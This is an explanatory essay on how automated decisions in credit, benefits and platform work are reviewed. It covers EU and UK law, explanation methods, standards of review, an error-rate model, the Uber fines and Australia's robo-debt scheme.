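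The lender could also defend its model with the same table. Among the people the model would have refused, 40 per cent repaid in both groups, and among those it would have approved, 90 per cent did. A refusal therefore indicates the same chance of repayment in either group. Cobbe and colleagues describe this disagreement over an American tool for predicting reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had classified black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. An imperfect model generally can't satisfy both standards when the underlying rates differ between groups, as repayment rates do in the table. Somebody has to choose between the standards, and the reviewer of a single application is badly placed to do so.

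An audit, which examines how a system performs over many cases, is better suited to this work. Lyons and colleagues draw the same distinction from Australian administrative law, where individuals can appeal decisions about themselves and an ombudsman can investigate problems that no single appeal would reveal. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), urged the country's tax service to plan a check of its automated selection tools as part of a project on preventing discrimination. The request covers whole systems and doesn't depend on any taxpayer's complaint.

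Auditors need data that a reviewer usually doesn't need. To compare ethnic groups, they have to know or estimate each person's ethnicity, and European law restricts the use of such information. A Dutch document available on 1848, a political information service, reports uncertainty among public service providers about whether the GDPR gives them sufficient grounds to process sensitive data when they investigate discrimination.

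A single file can still expose discrimination if the software uses a protected characteristic directly. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish case that the AP cites. A man whose loan application had been automatically rejected asked for an explanation and discovered that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. A reviewer could have found this by changing one entry and rerunning the model. She would learn much less from that test if the model had instead used postcodes or job titles that correlate with sex or language.

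Individual reviews and audits can support each other, because auditors may learn where to look from a run of similar complaints. But improving the model after an audit doesn't reopen earlier refusals. The organisation has to review those itself or invite the people concerned to apply again.

### Scores from outside, trade secrets and opaque models

Even a reviewer who can see everything the organisation holds may be unable to check how the algorithm worked, because the organisation often doesn't hold much. When a lender buys a credit score, the data and the formula stay with the bureau. The lender's reviewer can check that the lender received the right score and that she has compared it with the right cut-off, but not how the bureau calculated it.

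The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. When the applicant asked about the data and the calculation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in general terms how scoring worked, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also maintained that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

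The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender would have to explain a decision whose logic it didn't know, while the bureau, which did know the logic, would not. It left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

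The ruling means Article 22 can apply to the bureau, but it can also split the review in two. A reviewer at the bureau can examine the score, but only the lender can reconsider the loan, and its reviewer may be unable to examine the score. An applicant who doesn't know which of them made the mistake may have to ask both for a review.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people in her position to meaningful information about the logic involved. The court interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result.

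The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This standard serves the customer better than the engineer in the table at the start of the section, who needs the technical detail that the court thought would confuse people. An explanation that satisfies the law may therefore lack the detail needed to repeat the calculation.

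The court also ruled that national law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The customer can therefore have a refusal to explain reviewed, although few people would go through such proceedings over a phone contract.

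To avoid some of these problems, an organisation buying software can follow Cobbe and colleagues' recommendation to sign a contract that lets it audit the supplier or compel it to provide information. They mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because an outside company owned the system and its intellectual property had legal protection. The person affected may also see less than the organisation does. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes online recruitment tests that give the employer a more detailed result than they give the candidate, which makes it difficult or impossible for the candidate to defend herself against the result.

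A neural network, a type of machine-learning model, may combine its inputs through millions of numerical weights. An engineer with full access can read every weight and still be unable to say in ordinary terms why one applicant scored 592 and another 601.

### What an explanation can tell the reviewer

Explanation methods try to answer that question without examining the model's internal workings. The AP described what it expects of them in draft guidance on the right to an explanation, published in April 2026, with comments due by 26 May. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a person who asks about a decision should learn which personal data affected it, how much weight each factor had, and what intermediate scores or categories the software produced. A company with a genuine trade secret may limit the explanation but not withhold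 it entirely, and it must disclose the limitation and the reason for it.

The draft arranges models by how easily people can follow them. At one end is a formula for house prices in Groningen, which starts at 100,000 euros and adds 5,000 for every square metre. A reviewer can check that with a calculator. At the other end are models with many inputs that interact in irregular ways. PPC Land reports that the AP believes no available technique explains these models well enough for automated decisions. Before using such a model, an organisation has to work out whether it can meet its duty to explain.

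For many models in between, a reviewer can use two kinds of explanation. The first, factor weighting, divides a score among the inputs. A widely used method for this, SHAP, adds the inputs in different orders and averages the change each one makes. Another, LIME, makes small changes to a file, observes the new scores and fits a simple formula to them. The second, counterfactual explanation, identifies a change in the data that would have led to a different decision.

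The two kinds can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the lender's model used only missed payments and length of credit history. A typical applicant, with no missed payments and a long history, scores 640. An applicant with the borrower's two missed payments but a long history would score 602. An applicant with no missed payments but the borrower's short history would still score 640. The borrower, who has both the missed payments and the short history, scores 592.

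SHAP would average each fact's effect over the two orders. Her missed payments lower her score by 38 points if they come first and 48 if they come second, an average of 43. Her short history has no effect if it comes first and lowers her score by 10 points if it comes second, an average of 5. The two averages add up to the 48 points that separate her from the typical applicant. A longer history would have brought her to 602, and she would have got the loan, but a reviewer who saw only these averages might conclude that it would have brought her to 597, still short of 600. The averages are correct, but they don't predict what happens when one fact changes. The reviewer needs a counterfactual or a re-run to find that out.

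Either explanation can help her in a review. If the largest factor is an entry that looks wrong, she knows what to check. If the model gives great weight to something that should hardly matter, she has a reason to report it. If the score depends on a short credit history and the applicant has repaid loans abroad for 20 years, she has found a case that the model fits poorly.

She can't learn from either explanation whether the model *should* deduct 43 points for missed payments. Lyons and colleagues similarly point out that offering "recourse", which means showing people what they could change to get a different result, presumes that the original decision was right. Telling the borrower that she needs a longer credit history gives her advice for her next application but doesn't answer her objection to this decision.

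The AP is also cautious because an interdisciplinary study found that none of these methods yet explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. According to PPC Land, the AP's draft cites the study, which assessed how well the methods comply with the GDPR. Organisations may need to add information, such as why they included a factor. Cobbe and colleagues would go further because they think many problems lie outside the model, in the purpose chosen for it or the assumptions behind its use.

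If a reviewer asks a language model, the technology behind chatbots, why it recommended a refusal, the AP doesn't accept the reply as an explanation of the decision. In the AP's example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and, when asked why, replies that 3 times 3 is 9. The reply justifies the answer but doesn't show how the system produced it. A reviewer would learn more by changing only one fact in the application and running the system again several times to see whether the recommendation changes.

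## Correcting the old decision or making a new one

The borrower's reviewer has corrected the data and confirmed that the software worked as designed, but the score of 592 is still below the cut-off. After reading the file, the reviewer thinks the borrower would repay the loan anyway. The standard of review determines whether she may act on that opinion, because it sets out what she must find before she can change the outcome.

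### How much the first decision counts

In error correction, she has to identify a specific mistake, such as a wrong entry or an outdated cut-off, rather than rely on her opinion. She usually also has to show that the mistake affected the result. Including the namesake's payment was a mistake, but deleting it left the score below 600, so the refusal stands.

In a fresh decision, the reviewer answers the same question the software did, whether the lender should give this woman a loan. If the reviewer concludes that it should, the woman gets the loan, even if the reviewer has found no fault in the first decision.

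A reviewer who defers also looks at the whole case, but she needs a strong enough reason to depart from the first decision. American appeal courts, for example, overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only if they have a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge was mistaken. Suppose the lender wants borrowers to have at least a 90 per cent chance of repaying. The software puts this borrower's chance at 88 per cent and the reviewer puts it at 91. If she were deciding afresh, she would approve the loan. If she has to defer, a difference of three points is probably too small to justify overturning the refusal, but a permanent job that the software ignored might be reason enough.

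| Standard | Question for the reviewer | What she must find to change the outcome | The borrower at 592 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Does the decision contain a mistake? | A specific mistake that affected the result | Refused |
| Deference | Is there a good enough reason to depart from the decision? | A reason that outweighs the first decision | Approved only if the new job is a strong enough reason |
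| Fresh decision | Should the lender give her the loan? | Only that her own answer is yes | Approved |

Appeal judges defer to trial judges on the facts partly because the trial judge heard the witnesses and they did not. This reason doesn't apply to a credit score, because the software usually has no more information about the borrower than the reviewer has. A better reason to defer to the score is that the model may predict repayment more accurately than the reviewer can. That reason is weakest when the file contains information the model cannot use.

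Many laws call for a "review" or "reconsideration" without specifying a standard of review. An employee reconsidering her own employer's decision will probably start from that decision and look for reasons to change it, which in practice means deferring to it even if no rule requires her to.

### Britain's two options and their replacement

Until February 2026, British law let some people choose between having an automated decision reconsidered and having a new one made. Section 14 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, in the part on general processing, covered significant decisions that software made alone and that a law required or authorised, such as a decision on a benefit. The organisation had to tell the person in writing that software had made the decision. The person then had a month to ask it either to "reconsider the decision" or to take a new one not based solely on automated processing.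 The organisation had to comply and tell the person the outcome. The *Data Protection Act 1998* had offered the same two options.

Neither act defined "reconsider" or "new decision". On a natural reading, reconsidering a decision means asking whether to keep it, while taking a new decision means starting again. The 2018 act prohibited a purely automated answer only when a new decision was taken, so an organisation could have argued that re-running the software was an adequate reconsideration.

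Some organisations didn't distinguish between correcting the old decision and making a new one. On its web page *Data protection and your rights*, St Helens Council in north-west England told residents they could ask for an automated decision to be "reconsidered to reach a fresh decision". The council promised to tell them whether the outcome had changed. A resident might reasonably have expected an official to start again, but the official could equally have read the page as an instruction to check the old decision.

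Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations can now use software alone for many more decisions, but they must provide four safeguards, which Hogan Lovells lists as information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision. The ICO thought these safeguards made section 14 unnecessary, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*.

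The new requirements cover more people than section 14, which left out decisions necessary for a contract, such as many loan decisions. But nobody has an express right to a new decision any more. An organisation might meet the requirements by having an employee decide the case again or check the first decision for mistakes. The ICO's guidance covers human intervention and contesting a decision under separate headings, so the two may lead to different procedures. Ministers can make regulations that add detail to the safeguards or rule out particular measures as inadequate.

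### Laws that call for a fresh decision

American rules on employee health plans are much more specific. If a plan refuses to pay for treatment, the Department of Labor's claims regulation requires an internal review that gives no deference to the refusal. The reviewer cannot be the person who refused the claim or that person's subordinate. If the refusal depended on a medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a health professional with suitable training who did not advise on the first decision.

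The department wrote these rules for human decision-makers, and they don't fit software well. When an algorithm refuses a claim, no individual made the decision, so almost any employee counts as a different person. The ban on deference helps the patient more, since the reviewer can't uphold a refusal just because the software recommended it.

For many refusals that involve medical judgment, the patient can then go to an outside review organisation, which also decides afresh and can bind the plan. If the patient goes to court, the judge often defers to the plan's decision instead of deciding afresh. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that judges should decide benefit disputes afresh unless the plan gives its administrator discretion, and plans have commonly been drafted to give that discretion.

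Australia has offered fresh decisions on many government matters since the 1970s, through a process called merits review. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced an older tribunal in October 2024, has the powers of the official whose decision it reviews. It can confirm or change the decision, substitute its own, or send the case back with directions. A court, by contrast, usually considers only whether the official acted lawfully. If the official did not, the court tells the department to decide again.

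The tribunal doesn't presume that the department was right. It has to reach the "correct or preferable" decision, a test from the Federal Court's 1979 ruling in *Drake v Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs*. "Correct" applies where the law allows only one answer, such as the amount of a debt, and "preferable" applies where the law leaves a choice, such as whether to cancel a visa on character grounds.

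This test is the same when software makes the decision. Where the Migration Act allows merits review, an applicant refused by a program can ask for it as if an officer had refused them, and does not need a certificate that the program malfunctioned. But the tribunal can review a decision only if legislation gives it the power to, and many decisions are not covered.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive falls between these laws and the GDPR. Its review covers both the creditworthiness assessment and the loan decision, so a lender that only rechecks the arithmetic probably hasn't done enough. But the directive doesn't specify whether the reviewer may defer to the first assessment.

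Article 18 limits what the reviewer can decide. A lender may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations, so the reviewer can't approve the borrower at 592 out of sympathy. She has to redo the assessment and conclude that the borrower is likely to repay.

### When a review adds errors

A fresh decision gives a wrongly refused applicant the best chance of having the refusal overturned, because the reviewer can act on any kind of fault. It also gives the reviewer the most opportunities to overturn correct refusals. A short formula shows when corrections outnumber new mistakes.

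Let *p* be the share of contested refusals that are wrong. Let *s* be the probability that the reviewer overturns a wrong refusal, and *f* the probability that she overturns a correct one. After the review, two groups have the wrong outcome. One is the wrongly refused applicants whom she refuses again, who make up *p*(1 − *s*) of the total. The other is the rightly refused applicants whom she approves, who make up (1 − *p*)*f*. So:

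error after review = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose a reviewer overturns 70 per cent of wrong refusals and 10 per cent of correct ones. If 30 per cent of the contested refusals are wrong, review reduces the share of wrong outcomes from 30 to 16 per cent (0.30 × 0.3 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.16). If only 5 per cent are wrong, review raises it from 5 to 11 per cent (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.11).

A review lowers the error rate only if *ps* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *f*/(*s* + *f*). For this reviewer, the threshold is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5 per cent. Below that, there are so many correct refusals that the ones she overturns by mistake outnumber the wrong refusals she corrects.

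The standard of review changes *s* and *f*. A reviewer who defers to the original decision will miss more wrong refusals but overturn fewer correct ones. The table compares three reviews of 1,000 contested refusals, using invented probabilities.

| Review | Wrong outcomes left if 300 refusals were wrong | Wrong outcomes left if 50 refusals were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 50 |
| Error correction (overturns 20% of wrong refusals and no correct ones) | 240 | 40 |
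| Deference (40% and 2%) | 194 | 49 |
| Fresh decision (70% and 10%) | 160 | 110 |

With these numbers, error correction does better than fresh decisions when fewer than about 21 per cent of the contested refusals are wrong, and worse when more are. A lender with an accurate model therefore has a legitimate reason to limit its reviewers to correcting mistakes, although it also has a financial motive, because error correction is cheaper.

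The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Every refusal is either right or wrong. This is reasonable for the amount of a benefit, but less so for a decision that depends on judgment.
- The two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If refusing someone wrongly does three times as much harm as approving someone wrongly, the threshold for the fresh decision falls from 12.5 to about 4.5 per cent.
- The reviewer is equally accurate in both piles. In reality, someone who sees almost nothing but correct refusals may stop reading closely.
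- Only contested refusals count. The formula leaves out people who never ask for a review, as well as wrong approvals, which the people who benefit have no reason to contest.
- Accuracy is all that matters. The formula gives no value to a hearing and no cost to the wait for one.

An organisation also has to estimate the three quantities, since its files don't record which refusals were wrong. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, suggests slipping misleading data or outputs into the reviewer's work to see whether she catches them, which it compares to mystery shopping. The share she catches estimates *s*. If the organisation also adds sound refusals, the share of those she overturns estimates *f*. To estimate *p*, a lender could approve a random sample of the applicants it would have refused after a complaint and see how many repay, though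 some of these loans would go bad.

### Who asks for a review

The value of *p* depends on who complains. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), by the economist Steven Shavell, builds a theory of appeals on this point. It is about courts, but the reasoning applies to any review that starts with a request. The losing side often knows something about whether the first decision was wrong. If people who suffered an error appeal and the others mostly don't, many of the decisions that reach the appeal court will be wrong, and the court can correct them without rehearing every case. This may cost less than making every first decision more accurate.

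Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants, and 500 of the refusals are wrong. If half of the wrongly refused people ask for a review and only one in twenty of the others do, the reviewer receives 250 wrong refusals and 475 correct ones. Wrong refusals make up 5 per cent of all refusals but 34 per cent of those she reviews, so making a new decision in each case would lower the error rate. If instead one in ten people in each group asks for a review, only 5 per cent of the refusals she reviews are wrong, and the same reviewer would introduce more errors than she corrected.

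In Shavell's theory, the cost of appealing helps to separate wrongly refused applicants from rightly refused ones. Say a loan is worth 1,000 euros to each applicant. With the reviewer who makes a fresh decision, a wrongly refused applicant gains 700 euros on average by asking for review, because she has a 70 per cent chance of success, and a rightly refused one gains 100. If asking costs 200 euros in fees and effort, only the wrongly refused have reason to ask. If it costs 20 euros, both groups do. The state or the organisation could in principle set a fee that separates them.

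This sorting works less well for algorithmic decisions because it depends on the applicant knowing whether the refusal was wrong, and she can't tell that from a letter that mentions only her "payment history". A more specific explanation may therefore improve the reviews themselves, by helping people recognise when their case is weak. People also have to know that they can ask for a review. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the Dutch regulator found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know about their right to human intervention. A fee deters people without money whether or not they have been wronged, and European lenders generally can't charge one because the GDPR generally requires organisations to handle Article 22 requests free of charge.

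### Authority, time and independence

A reviewer who makes a new decision may have only her own judgment to support it, whereas a clerk who corrects a date of birth can rely on a passport. The reviewer therefore needs a position from which she can defend her judgment. The Dutch guidance was written mainly for people who take part before a decision is made, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers the same factors relevant to reviews afterwards.

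Authority means that the reviewer is allowed to change the outcome and can do so in the computer system. In one of the regulator's examples, monitoring software alerts a manager by email that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has shown him how to change anything in the system. A comment in National Law Review on the Uber fine advises businesses to check that their reviewers have enough information, authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation.

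Fear can stop reviewers from using the authority they formally have. When Poland's public employment services introduced an algorithm for profiling unemployed people, staff received a handbook explaining that the system recorded every change they made. A trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. They rarely changed the algorithm's result. In the formula, the warning probably lowered both *s* and *f*, which turns a fresh decision into a deferential one even though the rules stay the same. The Dutch regulator advises organisations not to punish reviewers for mistakes, but accepts that they need to monitor the quality of the work.

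A reviewer also needs time to read the file and reach her own view. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, says that human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent", but the first two can conflict. In the example above, 725 people asked the lender for a review. If correcting the data takes ten minutes a file and making a fresh decision takes an hour, the corrections would take about 120 hours in total and the fresh decisions 725 hours, or about a month's work for five full-time reviewers. If the lender promises fresh decisions but employs only one reviewer, she will either confirm the old decisions quickly or fall far behind.

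To be independent, a reviewer should not have made or supervised the first decision, because people are reluctant to conclude that they were wrong. She should also be free of pressure towards a particular answer. The Dutch guidance gives the example of a firm that handles claims for insurers and instructs its staff not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. American law bars most employee health plans from basing the hiring, pay or promotion of claims staff on how likely they are to support refusals.

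Authority and independence are hard to combine in one reviewer. A lender can easily give an employee the power to approve a loan, but it also pays her salary. An outsider isn't on its payroll, but she can't lend its money unless a law or a contract makes her decision binding. The Australian tribunal has both authority and independence because Parliament gave it the department's powers and kept it outside the department. The GDPR entitles the person to intervention "on the part of the controller", so the reviewer will usually be an insider.

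### Uber's deactivations

Uber drivers have tested in court how much a human has to contribute to a decision. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases brought by drivers from London against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Under Uber's protocols, these employees had to examine other facts besides the software's information.

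The court treated the decisions about three of the drivers as solely automated. It found that Uber had not explained how its employees influenced these decisions, and it saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* reports that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that Uber had not shown the team's checks to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before deciding whether to make a temporary block permanent.

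The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. A conversation is fairly good evidence that a person was involved, since the driver could give information the software didn't have, but it doesn't prove that the interviewer had an open mind. An employee could in theory examine a file carefully without speaking to anyone, but then the company needs notes or figures to show it.

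The drivers sought information, so the court did not have to decide how Uber should review a deactivation afterwards. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a penalty of 584,000 euros in October 2023 after Uber failed to comply with the court's order. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), Metikoš, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. A driver whose case a human has genuinely considered can lose that right along with the right to human intervention, even if the decision relied mostly on the algorithm.

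A separate complaint by 171 French drivers led to a much larger penalty. In August 2026, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022 and for failing to inform drivers properly. Uber's software had suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently closed some when the ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint, cites the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

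According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, the Dutch regulator accepted that Uber could have people review the original decisions later, but required this intervention to be effective and capable of changing the outcome, and found that it had been neither. This account is consistent with the regulator's 2025 guidance, but the official summaries do not mention it. The article alone is weak support for treating the fine as a ruling on what a review must involve.

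Uber disputes the findings. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that permanent deactivations were never automated and that suspensions were usually brief. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of European data protection regulators, states that Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, so a court may still reduce or annul the fine. The process might not have been lawful in Britain either. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) notes that the more permissive British rules still require a way to contest automated decisions and obtain a human review.

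### A second algorithm as the reviewer

If an organisation struggles to find enough capable people to review decisions, it could use different software instead. The legal scholar Marco Almada proposed a second, independent algorithm as one possible reviewer in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019), a paper on designing systems whose decisions people can contest.

Brazil's general data protection law of 2018 originally gave people the right to have a natural person review a solely automated decision. A presidential measure removed the words "by a natural person" that December, before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore a version of the requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, saying it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and affect credit risk analysis. Brazilians can still request a review,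 but the law doesn't require a human to do it.

A second algorithm can review decisions quickly, without fatigue or career concerns, and may treat like cases more consistently than a team of reviewers. But it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses 100 out of 1,000 reliable applicants, and a second model has the same error rate. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the second will approve about 90 of the 100. If both were trained on the same past loans, they may make most of the same mistakes, and the second might approve only 20. The lender could buy the second model from another company and use different data, but many companies train on similar credit records.

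One reason for a lender not to use the second model from the start, even if it is good enough to correct the first, is cost. Doctors often screen many people with a cheap test and give an expensive one only to those with a worrying result. Similarly, a lender could use basic credit data for everyone and run a more thorough analysis of bank statements for applicants who object. This is a reasonable use of a second algorithm, provided the organisation pays for better information instead of running a similar model again.

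Another objection is that software considers only what its designers anticipated. This objection was stronger when models could read only fixed fields. A current language model can read a letter about a new job and the attached employment contract. It still needs instructions about whether a new job may outweigh two missed payments, and the reasons it gives may not reflect how it reached its answer.

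Software can't meet the demand for a person who will listen and take responsibility. The lender can make a named manager answerable for the second algorithm, but that manager will not have considered the borrower's case. A borrower refused by two programs may feel, with some justification, that nobody at the lender has heard her. In Europe, the lender can't make the second algorithm the last step where Article 22(3) gives her a right to human intervention.

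A lender could still run a second, independent model before human review. It would check every refusal, including uncontested ones, and the lender would send the files on which the two models disagree to a human reviewer. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, about 90 of the 100 reliable applicants in the example would reach a person without having to ask. The reviewer would also receive some applicants whom the first model had rightly refused, and she would still need the authority to approve a loan.

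## Which rules the reviewer applies

A reviewer with full authority to approve the loan still needs a test for deciding whether to approve it. She could use the algorithm's rules, which at this lender means comparing a score with 600. She could use the law or policy behind the algorithm, such as a policy of lending to people who are likely to repay. Or she could use discretion, which lets her respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

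Even if the reviewer can make a new decision, she will always refuse a borrower with 592 points if she must still apply a cut-off above that score.

Public bodies usually have to rank the rules their reviewers apply. In an Australian merits review, as Lyons and colleagues note, the reviewer looks at the facts, the law and the policy, and the law takes priority over the policy. In a second *Drake* ruling, also from 1979, the tribunal decided that it would ordinarily also follow a lawful government policy, unless doing so would be unjust in the particular case. English courts similarly let a public body adopt a policy if it remains willing to listen to someone with something new to say. A private lender can give its reviewers almost any test that discrimination and consumer law allow.

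### From a score to a written standard

If a person wrote the algorithm's rules, a reviewer can read and apply them. For example, to apply an income limit on a benefit, she needs only the income figure.

A learned model gives her nothing comparable, only weights that interact. The reviewer could run the model again, but she would get 592 again.

A lender that wants more than a re-run of the model has to write a standard for its reviewers. The lender might start from the aim behind the cut-off, such as a 90 per cent chance of repayment. But nobody can reliably tell an 88 per cent chance from a 91 per cent one by reading a file, so the lender will probably give reviewers things they can check, such as a permanent job and an income well above the instalments. That checklist is a new rule, and it may be looser or stricter than the model.

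| Applicant | Is the score 600 or more? | Is she likely to repay? |
|---|---|---|
| The borrower, with 592 points and a new permanent job that the model ignores | No | Probably, because her income is now more secure |
| Another applicant with 592 points and no new information | No | Slightly less likely than the lender requires |
| An applicant with 610 points who lost her job last week | Yes | Doubtful |

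The applicant with 610 points got her loan, so she has no reason to complain. If the lender applies the written standard only to refusals, it will add some approvals and remove none.

The lender can find out how strict the checklist is by applying it to old files. If about 90 per cent of the borrowers who pass the checklist repaid, it is roughly as strict as the cut-off. If only 80 per cent did, it is less strict. The test requires files on borrowers who scored below 600, and the lender may have few of those.

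### The fortnightly rule and the average

In Australia's robo-debt scheme, the software's rule and the statute led to different results, and the debt reviewers did not all apply the same one. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview chapter of the Commission's report, which covers most of the history.

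Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's payment depends on her actual income in each fortnight, so that she gets help when she earns little. The Department of Human Services had long compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year, its officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches by asking the recipient, and if necessary the employer, for details. According to Terry Carney, a law professor who was then a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, only 7 per cent of mismatches used to end in a debt.

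The government adopted the new scheme in its May 2015 budget to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week asking recipients to go online and explain a mismatch. If a recipient didn't reply, or only confirmed her employer's total, the software averaged that total over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then raised a debt for any overpayment this implied and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

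Suppose a casual worker earned 10,400 dollars over eight fortnights and nothing in the other 18, when she claimed benefits. Under a simplified formula, the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. She declared no income for those 18 fortnights and correctly received 500 dollars in each. Her earnings average 400 dollars over all 26 fortnights, which would have cut each payment by 150 dollars. The software would therefore calculate an overpayment of 2,700 dollars, or 2,970 with the penalty, even though she owes nothing.

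To clear herself, she would have needed payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

Officials had known of the legal problem from the start. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The draft put forward for cabinet in March did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

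### Two tests for the same debt

*Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) explains that a person who disputed a debt could have two internal reviews before going to the tribunal, one by the original decision-maker and one by an authorised review officer.

The internal reviewers appear to have accepted averaged income if nobody had provided better evidence. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services in 2017, told the Royal Commission that the department thought it could rely on tax office data when it couldn't contact employers. She said that in hindsight this was "a flawed assumption", according to The New Daily's *Senior official admits ‘flawed assumptions’ underpinned robodebt* (2023).

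The department called averaging a "last resort". A Social Services lawyer used the same phrase in a 2017 opinion but cited no statute or case for it. Bundy said that in practice the department used averaging after two failed attempts to contact the recipient. Counsel for the commission objected that the department had other ways to get the information. InDaily's *Robodebt* (2023) reports that a department lawyer, Brian Sparkes, told staff they could still raise a debt if they had tried other ways to find out the person's income. This evidence comes from managers and lawyers, not from the review files, so some reviewers may have been stricter.

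The casual worker would have failed that test if she had lost her payslips. An internal reviewer could have corrected her employer's name, repeated the division by 26, and confirmed a debt she did not owe.

The tribunal had to apply the act itself. In March 2017, Carney set aside a robo-debt because an average could not prove what the person had earned in each fortnight. He reasoned that a debt exists only if a provision of the act creates one. The relevant provision requires a difference between what the person received and what they were entitled to. Entitlement depends on each fortnight's income, so an average would be good evidence only for someone whose earnings never varied. The department has to prove the difference, and it cannot treat a recipient's failure to disprove it as proof.

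He did not need to find a malfunction, since the software had divided correctly. He also did not need the discretion that Australian law gives officials to waive some debts in special circumstances, because a waiver forgives an existing debt and the casual worker had none.

Tribunal members reached different conclusions about averaging, although the same statute bound them all. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, cites the commission's count for 2016 to 2022, in which the tribunal questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in the circumstances in about 114. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the commission found that those 114 decisions did not consider the relevant provisions and legal principles. About one in five of the decisions counted therefore followed the department's practice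 without testing it against the statute.

### Why the scheme outlasted the rulings

Human Services complied with the tribunal's orders in individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this partly because few people knew about the rulings. The cases began in the tribunal's first tier, which heard them in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal to the second tier would usually have led to a published decision, but the department never appealed against a ruling that rejected averaging. Kyrou, a judge and then the tribunal's president, recounts that the department's lawyers found no legal error to appeal against. In May 2018, a reason given in one recommendation against appealing was that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

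The department also treated averaging as an open question because some tribunal members had accepted it, and in later cases it did not tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling. The law required the head of Social Services to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody told the head about them. Bundy had not read Carney's ruling. She told the commission that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

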